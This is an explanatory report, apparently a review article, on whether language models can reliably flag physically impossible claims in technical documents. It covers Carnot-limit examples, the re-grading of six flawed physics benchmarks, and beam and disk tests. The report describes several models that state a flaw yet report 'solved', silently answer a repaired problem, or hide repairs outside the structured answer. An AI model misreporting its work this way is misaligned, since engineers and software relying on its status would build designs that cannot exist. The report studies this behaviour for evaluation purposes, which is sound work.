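# Can Language Models Reliably Flag Physically Impossible Claims in Technical Documents?

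## What makes a technical claim physically impossible, and what a checker has to do

A physically impossible claim is one that no device or state could satisfy, because it breaks a law of physics or a limit that follows from the document's own data. Such claims appear in patent applications, scientific papers and grant proposals. Some come from people who hope to mislead, others from inventors who sincerely believe in their machine or scientists who made a calculation error. The people able to spot these claims are usually specialists with little time. Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026), in *SFBench*, a collection of expert-written test claims about materials, note that such checking takes deep knowledge and many hours, and scales badly as the number of claims grows.

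Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are obvious candidates for checking technical documents because they read fast and can do a fair amount of physics. Their task would be to flag claims, where a flag is a reviewer's statement that a particular claim is wrong or impossible. DARPA, the US military's research agency, already funds work in this direction through its *SciFy* programme, which aims to develop software that judges a technical claim by breaking it into parts that a program can verify.

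### Four kinds of claim

The clearest cases break a general law. A perpetual motion machine of the first kind does work with no energy input, which violates the conservation of energy. A machine of the second kind is harder to spot. An example is a ship that draws heat from the sea and turns all of it into motion, leaving only slightly colder water behind. The ship conserves energy but violates the second law of thermodynamics, under which no machine running in cycles can turn heat from a single source entirely into work with no other effect. A checker can reject either machine without numbers, as long as it correctly identifies what goes in and what comes out. Wadlow (2007), in *Patents for perpetual motion machines*, noted that inventors still steadily try to patent them, and that the best legal ground for refusal varies from case to case.

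Other claims look ordinary, and only a calculation shows that they are impossible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, wrote engineering problems about steel beams and spinning turbine disks. In one problem, a beam carries 2.211 times its reference load. Given its dimensions and the strength of its steel, the beam collapses at 1.701 times the reference load. The stated load is about 30% higher than that, so the beam cannot reach equilibrium under it, and a question about the bending moment left after unloading has no answer. A disk spinning above its burst speed is impossible in the same way.

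Data can also contradict each other. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. Given the loads and the stiffness of the beam and the bed, the left end must rise by 3.49 mm, but the problem includes a gauge reading that shows it sinking by 2.84 mm. A beam end can sink by that amount in other conditions, but this one cannot under these loads. The problem is a flawed twin, a copy of a valid problem in which the researchers changed one value or assumption to make the stated situation impossible. In a real document, a checker who found the contradiction would still not know which figure was wrong.

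An infeasible claim is one that experts judge unachievable with present knowledge and technology, a wider category than the physically impossible. Costello and colleagues give the example of a claim that an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum superconducts at temperatures up to 5.18 K. Their expert gave it the lowest mark on a five-point scale, because iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic and magnetism tends to break up the electron pairs on which conventional superconductivity depends. The expert called success highly improbable, which is weaker than calling it impossible. Such judgments can change, since a new technique can make an infeasible claim feasible. The *SFBench* experts also weighed theoretical limits, technological limits and empirical evidence together, so a low score alone does not show whether a claim breaks a law of nature or is only beyond present capabilities.

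### A generator and a heat pump

Suppose an inventor claims that a generator turns heat at 90 °C into electricity at 40% efficiency, with cooling at 25 °C. That efficiency does not sound outrageous, since a good steam power station reaches about the same.

A heat engine takes in heat Qh from a hot source at absolute temperature Th, delivers work W, and passes the rest, Qc = Qh − W, to something colder at temperature Tc. Under the second law, total entropy cannot fall. When heat crosses a boundary at a steady temperature, the entropy that goes with it is the heat divided by the absolute temperature, so the engine has to satisfy Qc/Tc ≥ Qh/Th. Putting Qh − W in place of Qc and rearranging gives

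W/Qh ≤ 1 − Tc/Th

This is the Carnot limit, named after the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who worked out the principle in 1824. The temperatures must be in kelvin, here 363 K and 298 K, which gives a limit of about 18%. At least 82 of every 100 units of heat drawn from the hot side must therefore end up in the cooling water. The inventor's machine would send only 60 there, which better materials or workmanship cannot make possible.

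A heat pump that takes heat from outdoor air at 0 °C and supplies it at 35 °C can deliver four units of heat for every unit of electricity. Energy is conserved because the other three units come from the outdoor air, though the claim can look like perpetual motion of the first kind. The International Energy Agency's *The Future of Heat Pumps* (2022) gives a ratio of around four for a typical home model. The second law limits the ratio to Th/(Th − Tc), which for these temperatures is 308/35, or about 8.8. A ratio of four is less than half of this limit, while a ratio of ten would exceed it and be impossible.

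So a checker who judged the two claims by how they sound could easily get both wrong. If the 40% generator existed, its 40 units of electricity could drive an ideal heat pump that took in heat at 25 °C and delivered more than 220 units at 90 °C, over twice what the generator had used. Together, the two machines would keep heating the hot side from lukewarm surroundings without any outside work, which is a less recognisable form of perpetual motion of the second kind.

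### The steps of the check

To reach either verdict, the checker extracts the claim, draws the boundary of the system, chooses the limit that applies, calculates that limit, compares the claim with it and reports the result. Somebody then checks the flag. An author can make any of these steps harder, usually without meaning to.

Extraction already has traps. Engineers sometimes use "efficiency" for the share of the theoretical maximum that a machine reaches, and 40% of the Carnot limit would be only about 7% of the heat, an unremarkable figure. Or the author leaves out an input. Lund (2006), in *Chena Hot Springs*, describes a 200 kW generator in Alaska that runs on water at just 74 °C, helped by cooling water at about 4 °C. Those temperatures allow at most 20%. With cooling at 25 °C the ceiling would be 14%. A claimed 17% would therefore be physically allowed in Alaska and impossible with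 the warmer cooling water, and a checker could not settle it at all if the author never gave the cooling temperature. (Allowed is not the same as achievable, of course. Power from low-temperature heat is inherently inefficient and needs bigger equipment, as Brasz and Holdmann (2005), in *Power production from a moderate-temperature geothermal resource*, observe, and 17% might well be infeasible there too.)

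A vague system boundary causes a similar problem. Some clocks are wound by everyday changes in air pressure or temperature, and they look like perpetual motion machines only to someone who leaves those changes out of the system. Costello and colleagues had the same general problem with unstated assumptions when they commissioned their test claims. They had to ask their experts to replace phrases such as "low temperature" with precise values, because other experts would not make the same assumptions.

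Authors seldom state which physical limit applies to their claim, so the checker must know. Carnot's formula applies to engines that run between a hot and a cold reservoir. It does not limit the efficiency of a fuel cell, which turns chemical energy directly into electricity. It can also set the limit too high. If the inventor's 90 °C refers to a stream of hot water that cools to 25 °C, most of the heat arrives at well below 90 °C. The limit is then 1 − Tc ln(Th/Tc)/(Th − Tc), or about 9.5%, so a claimed efficiency of 15% would be impossible even though Carnot's formula allows it.

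Aguilar and Lutz (2024), in *Correlated quantum machines beyond the standard second law*, showed that a microscopic engine can exceed the Carnot limit if it starts out statistically correlated with its surroundings, meaning that the state of one carries information about the state of the other. The engine draws work from the correlations as well as from heat. In their simulated example, the advantage faded over successive cycles. They present the result as an extension of the second law to a situation the standard version does not cover, so a checker that flagged it for the words "exceeds the Carnot efficiency" would be wrong. The result does not support the claim about the 90 °C generator, though, because in large machines the energy of the coupling between machine and surroundings is tiny compared with the energy of the machine itself, and the ordinary formula holds.

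A checker can also make simple calculation errors. Anyone who puts Celsius temperatures straight into Carnot's formula gets a limit of 72% for the generator and passes the impossible claim. Unstated assumptions can cause errors too. In Yang and Wang's beam problems, two different cross-sections meet over the middle support. Standard theory uses the strength of the weaker one at that point, but the original wording left this implicit. A checker who used the stronger one would conclude that 14 of the 20 overloaded beams in the main set could carry their loads.

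Yang and Wang compare the stated value, d, with the limit, c, using a signed margin, m = d/c − 1. For the two machines above, the margin is +123% for the generator and −55% for the heat pump. Rounding matters only when the margin is close to zero. A claimed efficiency of 18% would exceed the calculated limit of 17.9%, but if the inventor had rounded both temperatures to the nearest degree, the true limit could be as high as 18.1%. Similarly, when Yang and Wang allowed for rounding in the printed figures for their beams, every beam overloaded by 3% or less could be sound, while those overloaded by 10% or more stayed impossible in every combination they tried. A checker may also have to compare figures that are many pages apart, and DARPA warns that a capability can be unrealistic as a whole even when each of its parts is possible.

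A checker has to tell whoever acts on its answer that a claim is impossible. An engineer who asks for a number and gets one without a warning will probably go ahead with a design that cannot exist. The way the question is put can hide the problem, since three of the four quantities that Yang and Wang requested for each overloaded beam have valid answers and only the fourth has none. Flagging a claim as impossible takes less support than clearing it. Under the *SFBench* grading rules, one sound reason is enough to explain why a claim is infeasible, but an explanation of why a claim is feasible must cover every aspect that the expert considers crucial. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a document is sound.

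How hard a flag is to check depends on the physics. Anyone with a calculator can redo the generator calculation in a minute if the flag gives both temperatures and the formula. For the beams and disks, Yang and Wang wrote two independent solvers and computed every limit with both. If the author has left out an input, the flag should be conditional. For example, 40% efficiency from heat at 90 °C is impossible unless the cooling side is at −55 °C or below. That at least tells the author which input to supply.

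### What "reliably" would require

Suppose a checker reads 100 documents, 10 of which contain one impossible claim each. It flags one claim in each of 12 documents. Eight of the flags are correct, and the other four are in documents with no impossible claims.

If 10 of 100 documents contain a given flaw, the base rate is 10%. A reviewer might flag 12 documents, of which 8 have the flaw and 4 are sound. Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 8 out of 12, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound documents that the reviewer flags, 4 out of 90, or about 4%. A flag counts as right only if it names the actual flaw, so a complaint about a mislabelled graph does not count if the document's flaw is a perpetual motion machine.

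Any one of these numbers is easy to inflate. A reviewer can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or perfect precision by flagging only the most blatant case. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which has nothing to do with the reviewer's skill. Where impossible claims are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can leave most flags wrong. In Yang and Wang's main comparison, half of the beams and half of the disks are flawed. That is a sensible way to measure recall and false alarms, but it is little guide to what precision would be in a patent office.

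A screening tool flags documents for a person to judge. It needs high recall above all, because people will tend to check the documents it doesn't flag less carefully. Precision can be modest. An office that can review fifty flagged documents a week could accept 30% precision, or 15 real catches and 35 false alarms, as long as the false-alarm rate was low enough to keep the total near fifty. A rough estimate of the base rate is enough to plan that workload.

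When a tool decides alone, nobody corrects its mistakes. Each miss approves something impossible and each false alarm rejects sound work, so recall and precision would both have to be close to 100%, and the false-alarm rate close to zero. Whoever deployed the tool would also need a good estimate of the base rate of flawed claims in the documents it screens, since precision measured on a half-flawed test set would not apply to them. Good average performance would not be enough either, because false alarms do the most harm when they fall on unusual but correct work, such as the correlated quantum engine. The tool would also need to be able to answer "cannot tell" when the cooling temperature is missing.

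## How well models calculate in physics and engineering

A checker needs to calculate well to catch impossible claims that look ordinary. The best models of late 2026 calculate about as well as specialists, and possibly better, on written problems with a definite answer. Published scores made models look worse than this for a long time, partly because several well-known physics tests contained many mistakes.

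Models score highest on the 50 unpublished problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which were collected from working theoretical physicists. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. One problem asks for the typical width of the disturbances that first develop just above a flat plate when a fluid flows over it. Solving it requires simulating the flow in three dimensions and measuring the pattern that appears. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra got 98% of the answers right when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without internet access it got 92%, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Chandra and colleagues take the small differences between scores with and without internet access as a sign that leading models have memorised much of the literature.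 This knowledge should help a checker find the limit that applies to a claim.

These are "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with a known technique. Calculating a physical limit is usually this kind of problem. But Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen the right question and put it in a form that can be calculated. Nobody has done that preparation for an inventor's claim. A smaller caveat is that some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems. A few solutions may therefore have leaked, and if a contributor and a model made the same mistake, the model's answer would count as correct.

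Scores on CritPt, another test of research-level physics, seem to contradict these results. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, by Zhu, Inafuku and colleagues (2025), tests whether models can reason through the open-ended challenges of frontier research. More than 50 physicists wrote the test's unpublished problems, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as modelled on entry-level research projects. The best score on the original version is 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to *CritPt Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6-Astra answered nearly everything in the other set of unpublished research problems, but on CritPt it did no better than the 32% of an earlier OpenAI model, as Sous (2026) noted in *Is Physics Dead?*.

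### The re-grading of six physics tests

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a Yale-led team that included Sous, suspected that the tests were flawed. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they asked faculty members and graduate researchers to examine six tests. Three draw on existing exercises: UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains advanced problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CritPt, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), and CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory.

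GPT-5.6-Sol, the OpenAI model that scored 32% on CritPt, attempted 502 questions from four of the six tests: UGPhysics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and HLE-Physics. The original graders rejected 250 of its answers, and physics PhD students reviewed them all. The students attributed only 12 of the rejections to the model, meaning that the question was well posed, the answer key was correct and the model's answer was wrong. Another 95 answers were correct, but the grader had marked them wrong. For the remaining 143, the question or its answer key was defective.

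Some grading failures came from faults in the grading software, the answer key or the question. For the tension in a rope around three balls, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and the PHYBench key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the software gave no credit because they were written differently. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars asks for the ratio of two quantities, neither of which can be negative. The key was −√2, an impossible value caused by an arithmetic error in the last line. The model had given the correct answer, 2 − √2. A CritPt challenge asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions for spin it used, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

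For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the reviewers checked questions whether or not the model had failed them. They found defects in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they examined and in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions, and repaired most of these. On the other four tests they removed the defective questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score per attempt then changed as follows:

| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
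|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Press reports such as The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describe a rise on CritPt from 32% to 94.4%. The 94.4% is the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in four attempts. The expected success rate for a single attempt is 87.5%.

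Most of the rise on CritPt did not come from correcting the questions. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges with their original wording under the Yale team's procedure. The official answers are not public, so the Yale team derived its own. The team also let GPT-5.6-Sol use software tools, which Artificial Analysis does not allow. Tools cannot explain the whole rise, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked without them for the Yale team and still went from 17.7% to 54.6% after the corrections. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems, and Ansari and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on that version.

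On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, a question reached the reviewers only if the model failed every one of up to five attempts. This left out occasional mistakes, so 12 errors in 250 is not the model's error rate. Even on the cleaned HLE-Physics, the average attempt gets about 21% of the questions wrong. The reviewers also disagreed on some cases. Two people read 196 of the 250 and disagreed on 56, and a third person settled each dispute. In 22 of those disputes, one reader had blamed the model. If all 22 had been decided against the model, the total would be at most 34 model errors in 250, so the main finding holds.

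### Whether a faulty key can flatter a model

A faulty key usually makes a good model look worse, because a correct answer fails to match it. Suppose a share f of a test's questions is faulty. A model answers a share a of the sound questions correctly, and its answers happen to match the key on a share b of the faulty ones. Then

score = (1 − f)a + fb

The reviewers found 86 faulty questions among the 202 in HLE-Physics, so the faulty fraction, f, is about 0.43. A model that did the physics perfectly but never matched a faulty answer key would score only 57%. If GPT-5.6-Sol also never matched a faulty key, its original score of 47.3% means it answered about 82% of the sound questions correctly, close to the 78.7% that the team later measured.

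Faulty questions can also raise the score, if b is larger than a. This is unlikely for a strong model but possible for a weak one, which might match a wrong key by guessing, by having memorised a published solution that contains the mistake, or by sharing the question writer's misconception. One UGPhysics question is whether a lightly damped particle can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than a critically damped one. It can, because it may pass through that position early and settle later. The key's answer is no, apparently because its writer confused the first arrival with settling. GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes and lost the point, which a model relying on a half-remembered textbook rule would have gained.

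Nobody knows how often this happened, because the Yale team did not review the 252 answers that the graders accepted. On those four tests, the team removed faulty questions that the model had failed but kept any that it had passed, which tends to raise the corrected scores. CritPt and CMT-Benchmark do not have this bias, and GPT-5.6-Sol still scored about 87% on both.

Grading errors can also change which model seems best. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% on PHYBench, well behind Claude Fable 5 (39.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.5%). Afterward, it was narrowly ahead of both, and all three were within three points of each other. Mathematics tests also contain errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in June 2026 and removed 12 more, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

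### Engineering problems

Results on engineering tests looked discouraging in 2025. *EngiBench* (2025) has three levels of difficulty. The hardest consists of open-ended tasks in which a model must extract information, weigh competing goals and handle uncertainty. *SoM-1K* (2025) contains about a thousand strength-of-materials problems with text and schematic diagrams. Yang and Wang, summarizing tests like these, report that the best model scored below 60% on the harder strength-of-materials and physics sets. They also mention an AI system that outscores the top human competitor in olympiad physics.

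Their own results from autumn 2026, graded against a double-checked key, are much better. The 52 standard problems cover cases such as a heated column that may buckle or a cracked strip that shrinks as it cools. GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each solved all 52.

A further 25 problems combine two regimes that textbooks tend to treat separately. For instance, a beam bends elastically, then yields in places, and is then unloaded. Of the 14 models, GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5 solved all 25 problems, five others solved at least 22, and the small Haiku 4.5 solved none. Some of the good scores were inconsistent across runs. GPT-6-Sol solved 23 problems in its first run, but solved only 16 of the 25 in every one of its three runs. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 every time.

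Models in the middle of the table mostly failed by using a textbook shortcut where it does not hold. One problem concerns a curved strip, clamped at both ends, that snaps through to the other side when pressed in the middle. A common shortcut describes the strip's bending with a single wave shape. In one worked example, the shortcut gives the snapping force to within 0.3%, but its bending moment at the clamps is off by 68%. Testing the shortcut on the force alone would not reveal this error.

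Yang and Wang asked 12 models for only the limit, either the collapse load of a beam or the burst speed of a disk. The largest median error of any model was 0.014%, about 1/700 of a 10% overload.

### What still goes wrong

Ansari and colleagues also looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept getting wrong after the corrections. Several of the mistakes would matter to somebody checking a claim. In a problem about an exploding projectile, all four attempts combined the fragments' landing positions using a rule about their centre of mass. That rule describes all the fragments at one instant, but they can land at different times. Applying Carnot's formula to a fuel cell is a similar mistake, because it uses correct physics in a situation the physics doesn't cover.

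In another case, all four attempts accepted a claim that a system is superconducting and overlooked a permitted case in which electrons cannot hop between sites. This kind of oversight is especially risky when flagging impossible claims, because calling a device impossible means ruling out every case the claim allows. The model also sometimes answered a similar question instead of the one asked. For example, it correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. A checker who made the same kind of mistake might compare an inventor's figure with the wrong limit.

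Models have a more general weakness with figures. The Yale team tested only text and set aside 549 PRISM-Physics questions that depended on images. *SoM-1K* reported persistent trouble with diagrams in 2025, and current models have not fully overcome it. Chartography, a test by the data company Surge AI, uses professional graphics such as contour maps and engineers' frequency plots. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6% on it, GPT-6-Astra scores 71%, and Fable 5.1 scores 46.2%, despite Fable's perfect score on the 52 standard mechanics problems. Skill at written problems may not help much if the impossible part of an invention is visible only in a drawing.

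### Tests that assume a sound question

One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that there was not enough information to determine the answer, as a good checker should. The answer key gives 33 nanoseconds, so the model lost the point, whereas a random guess would have had a one-in-three chance of earning it. Ansari and colleagues warn that training models on flawed tests risks reinforcing incorrect behaviour. Training on this question would teach a model to pick an option without mentioning the missing information.

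The reviewers removed that question. Across the six tests, they dropped the unsound questions they found or supplied what was missing, which makes the scores a better measure of calculation. But because every remaining question is supposed to have an answer, a model loses no points for never objecting. TheoPhysEval has the same limitation. A model could score close to 100% on all of these tests and still accept a beam loaded far beyond collapse. In Yang and Wang's paired tests, some models did this even though they could calculate the collapse load almost exactly.

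## Why a model can notice an impossible design and still accept it

A model that calculates a limit correctly may still accept a design that breaks it. In two studies in October 2026, Yang and Wang of Santa Clara University measured recognition and rejection separately. A model recognizes a flaw if it states the flaw anywhere in its reply. It rejects an impossible problem if its formal answer declines the problem, either with the status "cannot solve" or by withholding a required value. Recognition may be enough when an engineer reads the whole reply, but rejection is necessary when software reads only the status.

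### Thirty pairs of mechanics problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, gave 14 models 30 valid problems and a flawed twin of each, with six pairs for each of five kinds of flaw. In some flawed twins, a beam carries more than its collapse load, or a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed. Others describe a snap-through switch made from a curved strip that is too flat to snap, or a disk that still grips its shaft after a spin test that must have loosened it. The fifth kind is the beam with the contradictory gauge reading. The prompt asked for a solution and a status, "solved" or "cannot solve", and did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

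The valid twin of each flawed problem serves as a control. If a model rejects both, it may just be rejecting hard problems. If it accepts the flawed problem and gets the valid one wrong, it may not know the mechanics.

Two solvers that use different numerical methods had to agree to one part in a million on every graded answer. OpenSees, a widely used structural simulation program, also confirmed every planted flaw in three of the five categories. In the gauge problem, a 510 kN load sits 1.6 m from the right end of a 7.8 m beam, and the left 2.15 m lifts clear of the bed. The equations have only one solution for these loads, so the gauge cannot be showing another position where the left end stays down.

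OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra calculated that the left end rises, pointed out that the gauge reading contradicts this and rejected the problem. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also called the reading inconsistent, but then ignored the gauge, solved the rest of the problem and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed in contact. Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading without questioning it.

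Across all 30 pairs, the counts in the first run were:

| Model | Valid twins solved | Flawed twins rejected | Flawed twins recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 26 | 29 | 29 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 26 |
| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 24 |
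| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Models that solve more valid problems tend to reject more flawed ones, but there are big exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved only 18 valid problems and rejected 28 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 25 and rejected 7. The ten rejections by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, are not evidence that it found the flaws, because the reason it gave each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. It also rejected 14 valid problems. Of the 279 rejections by the other 13 models, 275 named the planted flaw.

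Yang and Wang later found a weakness in the test. The altered figure alone, such as the load or the speed, separated flawed from valid problems almost perfectly, so a model could have identified a flawed problem just from an extreme number. They removed this cue in their next study.

### What the models wrote when they missed a flaw

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed twins. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they answered a repaired version of the problem and still reported "solved". In eight of these 11, they ignored the gauge. In two, they replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam could carry, and in one, they treated the supposedly tight disk as loose. In the twelfth reply, Opus 5 combined the bending moments at collapse with the impossible load, which gave a number that doesn't describe any state of the beam.

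Repairing a problem can be helpful, since someone with a faulty gauge would probably want the calculation done without its reading. But the model has not established that the gauge is the faulty part, and the user may never learn that the model left the reading out. Five of the 11 repairs appeared only in the running text, outside the structured answer that software would read.

Older and smaller models made more basic mistakes. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, and in 5 of those it still gave numbers for the impossible state. In 14 cases, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Haiku 4.5 neither checked nor mentioned the flaw in 21 of 30 cases.

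Strong models can overlook flaws too, but they are much better at catching them when asked to look. Yang and Wang used another 20 pairs based on standard, single-topic problems, with flaws such as missing data or a structure that is free to move. The seven best solvers missed the flaw in 43 of 140 attempts, and in 25 of those 43 they neither checked nor mentioned it. Telling the models to look for missing, contradictory or impossible data, and giving them a "flawed" status to report, cut the misses to 5, with two false alarms. When their task was to find errors planted in worked solutions, the same seven models found 143 of 147.

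### Beams and disks at a known distance from the limit

A missed flaw is easier to interpret if the size of the violation is known. For *Calculation and rejection diverge*, Yang and Wang set the load on each beam and the speed of each disk at a chosen margin m above or below its collapse load or burst speed. They tested 12 models in 4,860 calls.

The collapse load of one of these beams takes only a few lines to work out. A steel cross-section can carry bending up to a certain value, its plastic moment Mp. After that it turns like a stiff hinge, still resisting with Mp but no more. A span that is held at both ends collapses once hinges have formed at the ends and under the load. Suppose the span is 4.5 m long, the load P sits 1.8 m from one end and 2.7 m from the other, and Mp is 213.4 kN·m. If the loaded point drops by a small distance δ, the end hinges turn by δ/1.8 and δ/2.7, and the middle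 hinge turns by the sum of the two. The work done by the load must equal the work absorbed by the hinges:

Pδ = 2Mp(δ/1.8 + δ/2.7)

This gives P = 395 kN. The reference load is 340 kN, so the beam collapses at 395/340 = 1.162 times the reference load. The problem specifies 1.511 times, or 514 kN, which gives m = 1.511/1.162 − 1 = 0.30. No arrangement of bending moments within the steel's strength can balance that load. In one version of the test, the prompt also asked for the collapse load. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did essentially this calculation and gave the correct 1.162, but still reported the problem as "solved" with the specified load of 1.511.

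The beam loaded to 2.211 times its reference load, met earlier, is also 30% past collapse. Its impossible question concerns the bending moment left over the middle support. Unloading is elastic, so

M_left = M(λ) − λM_e

Here λ is the load factor, M(λ) is the moment under the full load, and M_e is the elastic moment per unit of load factor. M(2.211) does not exist because the beam collapses before the load factor reaches 2.211. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, but it still gave the moment left after unloading from the point of collapse and reported "solved".

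The best models are already close to perfect on problems like these. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 flawed designs in the main set and a finer set, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit. GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected any of the 70 valid designs.

Three other models accepted most of the 20 impossible beams. Opus 4.8 rejected none, Opus 5 rejected one and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected two, though each solved at least 19 of the 20 valid beams. They did better on the 18 disks, rejecting 5, 9 and 17 respectively. Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 18 disks but only three beams. Rather than accepting most of the others, it gave no answer for 15 beams, mostly after running out of time. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the impossible beams, but it also rejected 15 of the 20 valid ones.

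### Poor calculation and unclear wording

Imprecise calculation cannot explain these results. When the models calculated only the limit, their median errors were at most 0.014%, far too small to make a load 10% or 30% past collapse look safe. Yang and Wang had also expected the disk limit to be harder to calculate than the beam limit. If calculation were the problem, the models should have accepted more impossible disks than impossible beams, but these three accepted more impossible beams. However, a model may calculate less carefully when the limit is only one step in a longer task.

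Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together accepted 74 flawed designs in the main set. In 27 of the replies accepting them, all from the two Opus models, the model stated the violation or gave a limit below the design's stated value. In another 29, the answer fitted a changed problem, such as one with a stronger beam section at the middle support, but the reply didn't mention the change. The remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

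The original wording did not rule out the stronger section, which would make most of the impossible beams workable. This could also excuse accepting those beams, but not the six that are impossible with either section. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected only one of those six, and Opus 4.8 rejected none. The models also used the stronger section only where it made an otherwise impossible design workable, and used the weaker one on valid beams where the choice mattered. In one reply, Opus 5 noted that the weaker section would make the last question unanswerable, then used the stronger section and reported "solved".

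Yang and Wang then tested the same 40 beams with both the original text and a clarified text that named the weaker section and declared all the data exact. With the clarified text, rejections of the 20 flawed beams rose from 0 to 5 for Opus 5 and from 1 to 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The clarified text stopped Opus 5 from using the stronger section, but it still accepted 15 flawed beams, and its responses for 13 of them included a statement that the load was impossible. Unclear wording therefore explains at most a few of the misses.

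### The cost of saying "cannot solve"

The answer format may also lead a model to report "solved" even when it has noticed an impossible quantity. Each beam problem has a single status, so a model that declines to give the one impossible quantity must also discard three valid answers.

The first test of this idea, in which Yang and Wang compared three formats on the original beams, looked encouraging. With the ordinary format, Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 flawed beams. With instructions to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, it rejected 10. With a separate status for each answer, it rejected 14, and in all 14 it declined only the impossible quantity and answered the other three correctly. None of the formats produced a false alarm.

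Yang and Wang then made two predictions, and both were wrong. On a flawed disk, a model that rejects the whole problem loses only one valid answer, so they expected separate statuses to recover at most 35% of the misses, but these recovered four out of five. For new beams, they varied the number of valid answers a model would lose by rejecting the problem, and expected the rejection rate to fall by at least 30 percentage points as this number rose from zero to three. Opus 5's rejections instead rose from 14 out of 20 to 18. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected nearly everything in every version of this test, so its results don't show whether the number of lost answers matters.

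The advantage of separate statuses did not carry over to new designs either. With separate statuses, Opus 5 made four more rejections on beams and three fewer on disks than with the reworded single status. Format clearly affects what models report, but nobody has shown that one format works best in general.

Scoring during training and testing might matter more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), whose work Yang and Wang cite, argue that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing over abstaining. Yang and Wang tried to reverse this incentive in the prompt. Models would gain one point for being right, lose nine for a mistake and get nothing for declining. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

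p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

which is positive only when p is above 0.9. Under this rule both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 flawed disks without false alarms, up from 9 and 5. On beams they improved only to 7 and 6 out of 20. Haiku 5.5, meanwhile, rejected 16 of 20 valid beams.

These results are compatible with the incentive explanation but do not prove it. The prompt also reminds the model that it may decline, which could explain the effect by itself. The rule does not reward finding a flaw, since a correct rejection and giving up both earn zero points. Adding a sentence to a prompt is also a weak substitute for changing how a company trains its models.

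Giving the models a Python tool made no clear difference to how many flawed designs they rejected. Opus 5 rejected 10 of 38 both with and without it. For 22 of the 28 designs it accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the value the design stated. Fable 5.1 went from 32 rejections to 36 with the tool, which could easily be chance.

### Asking only whether the design can exist

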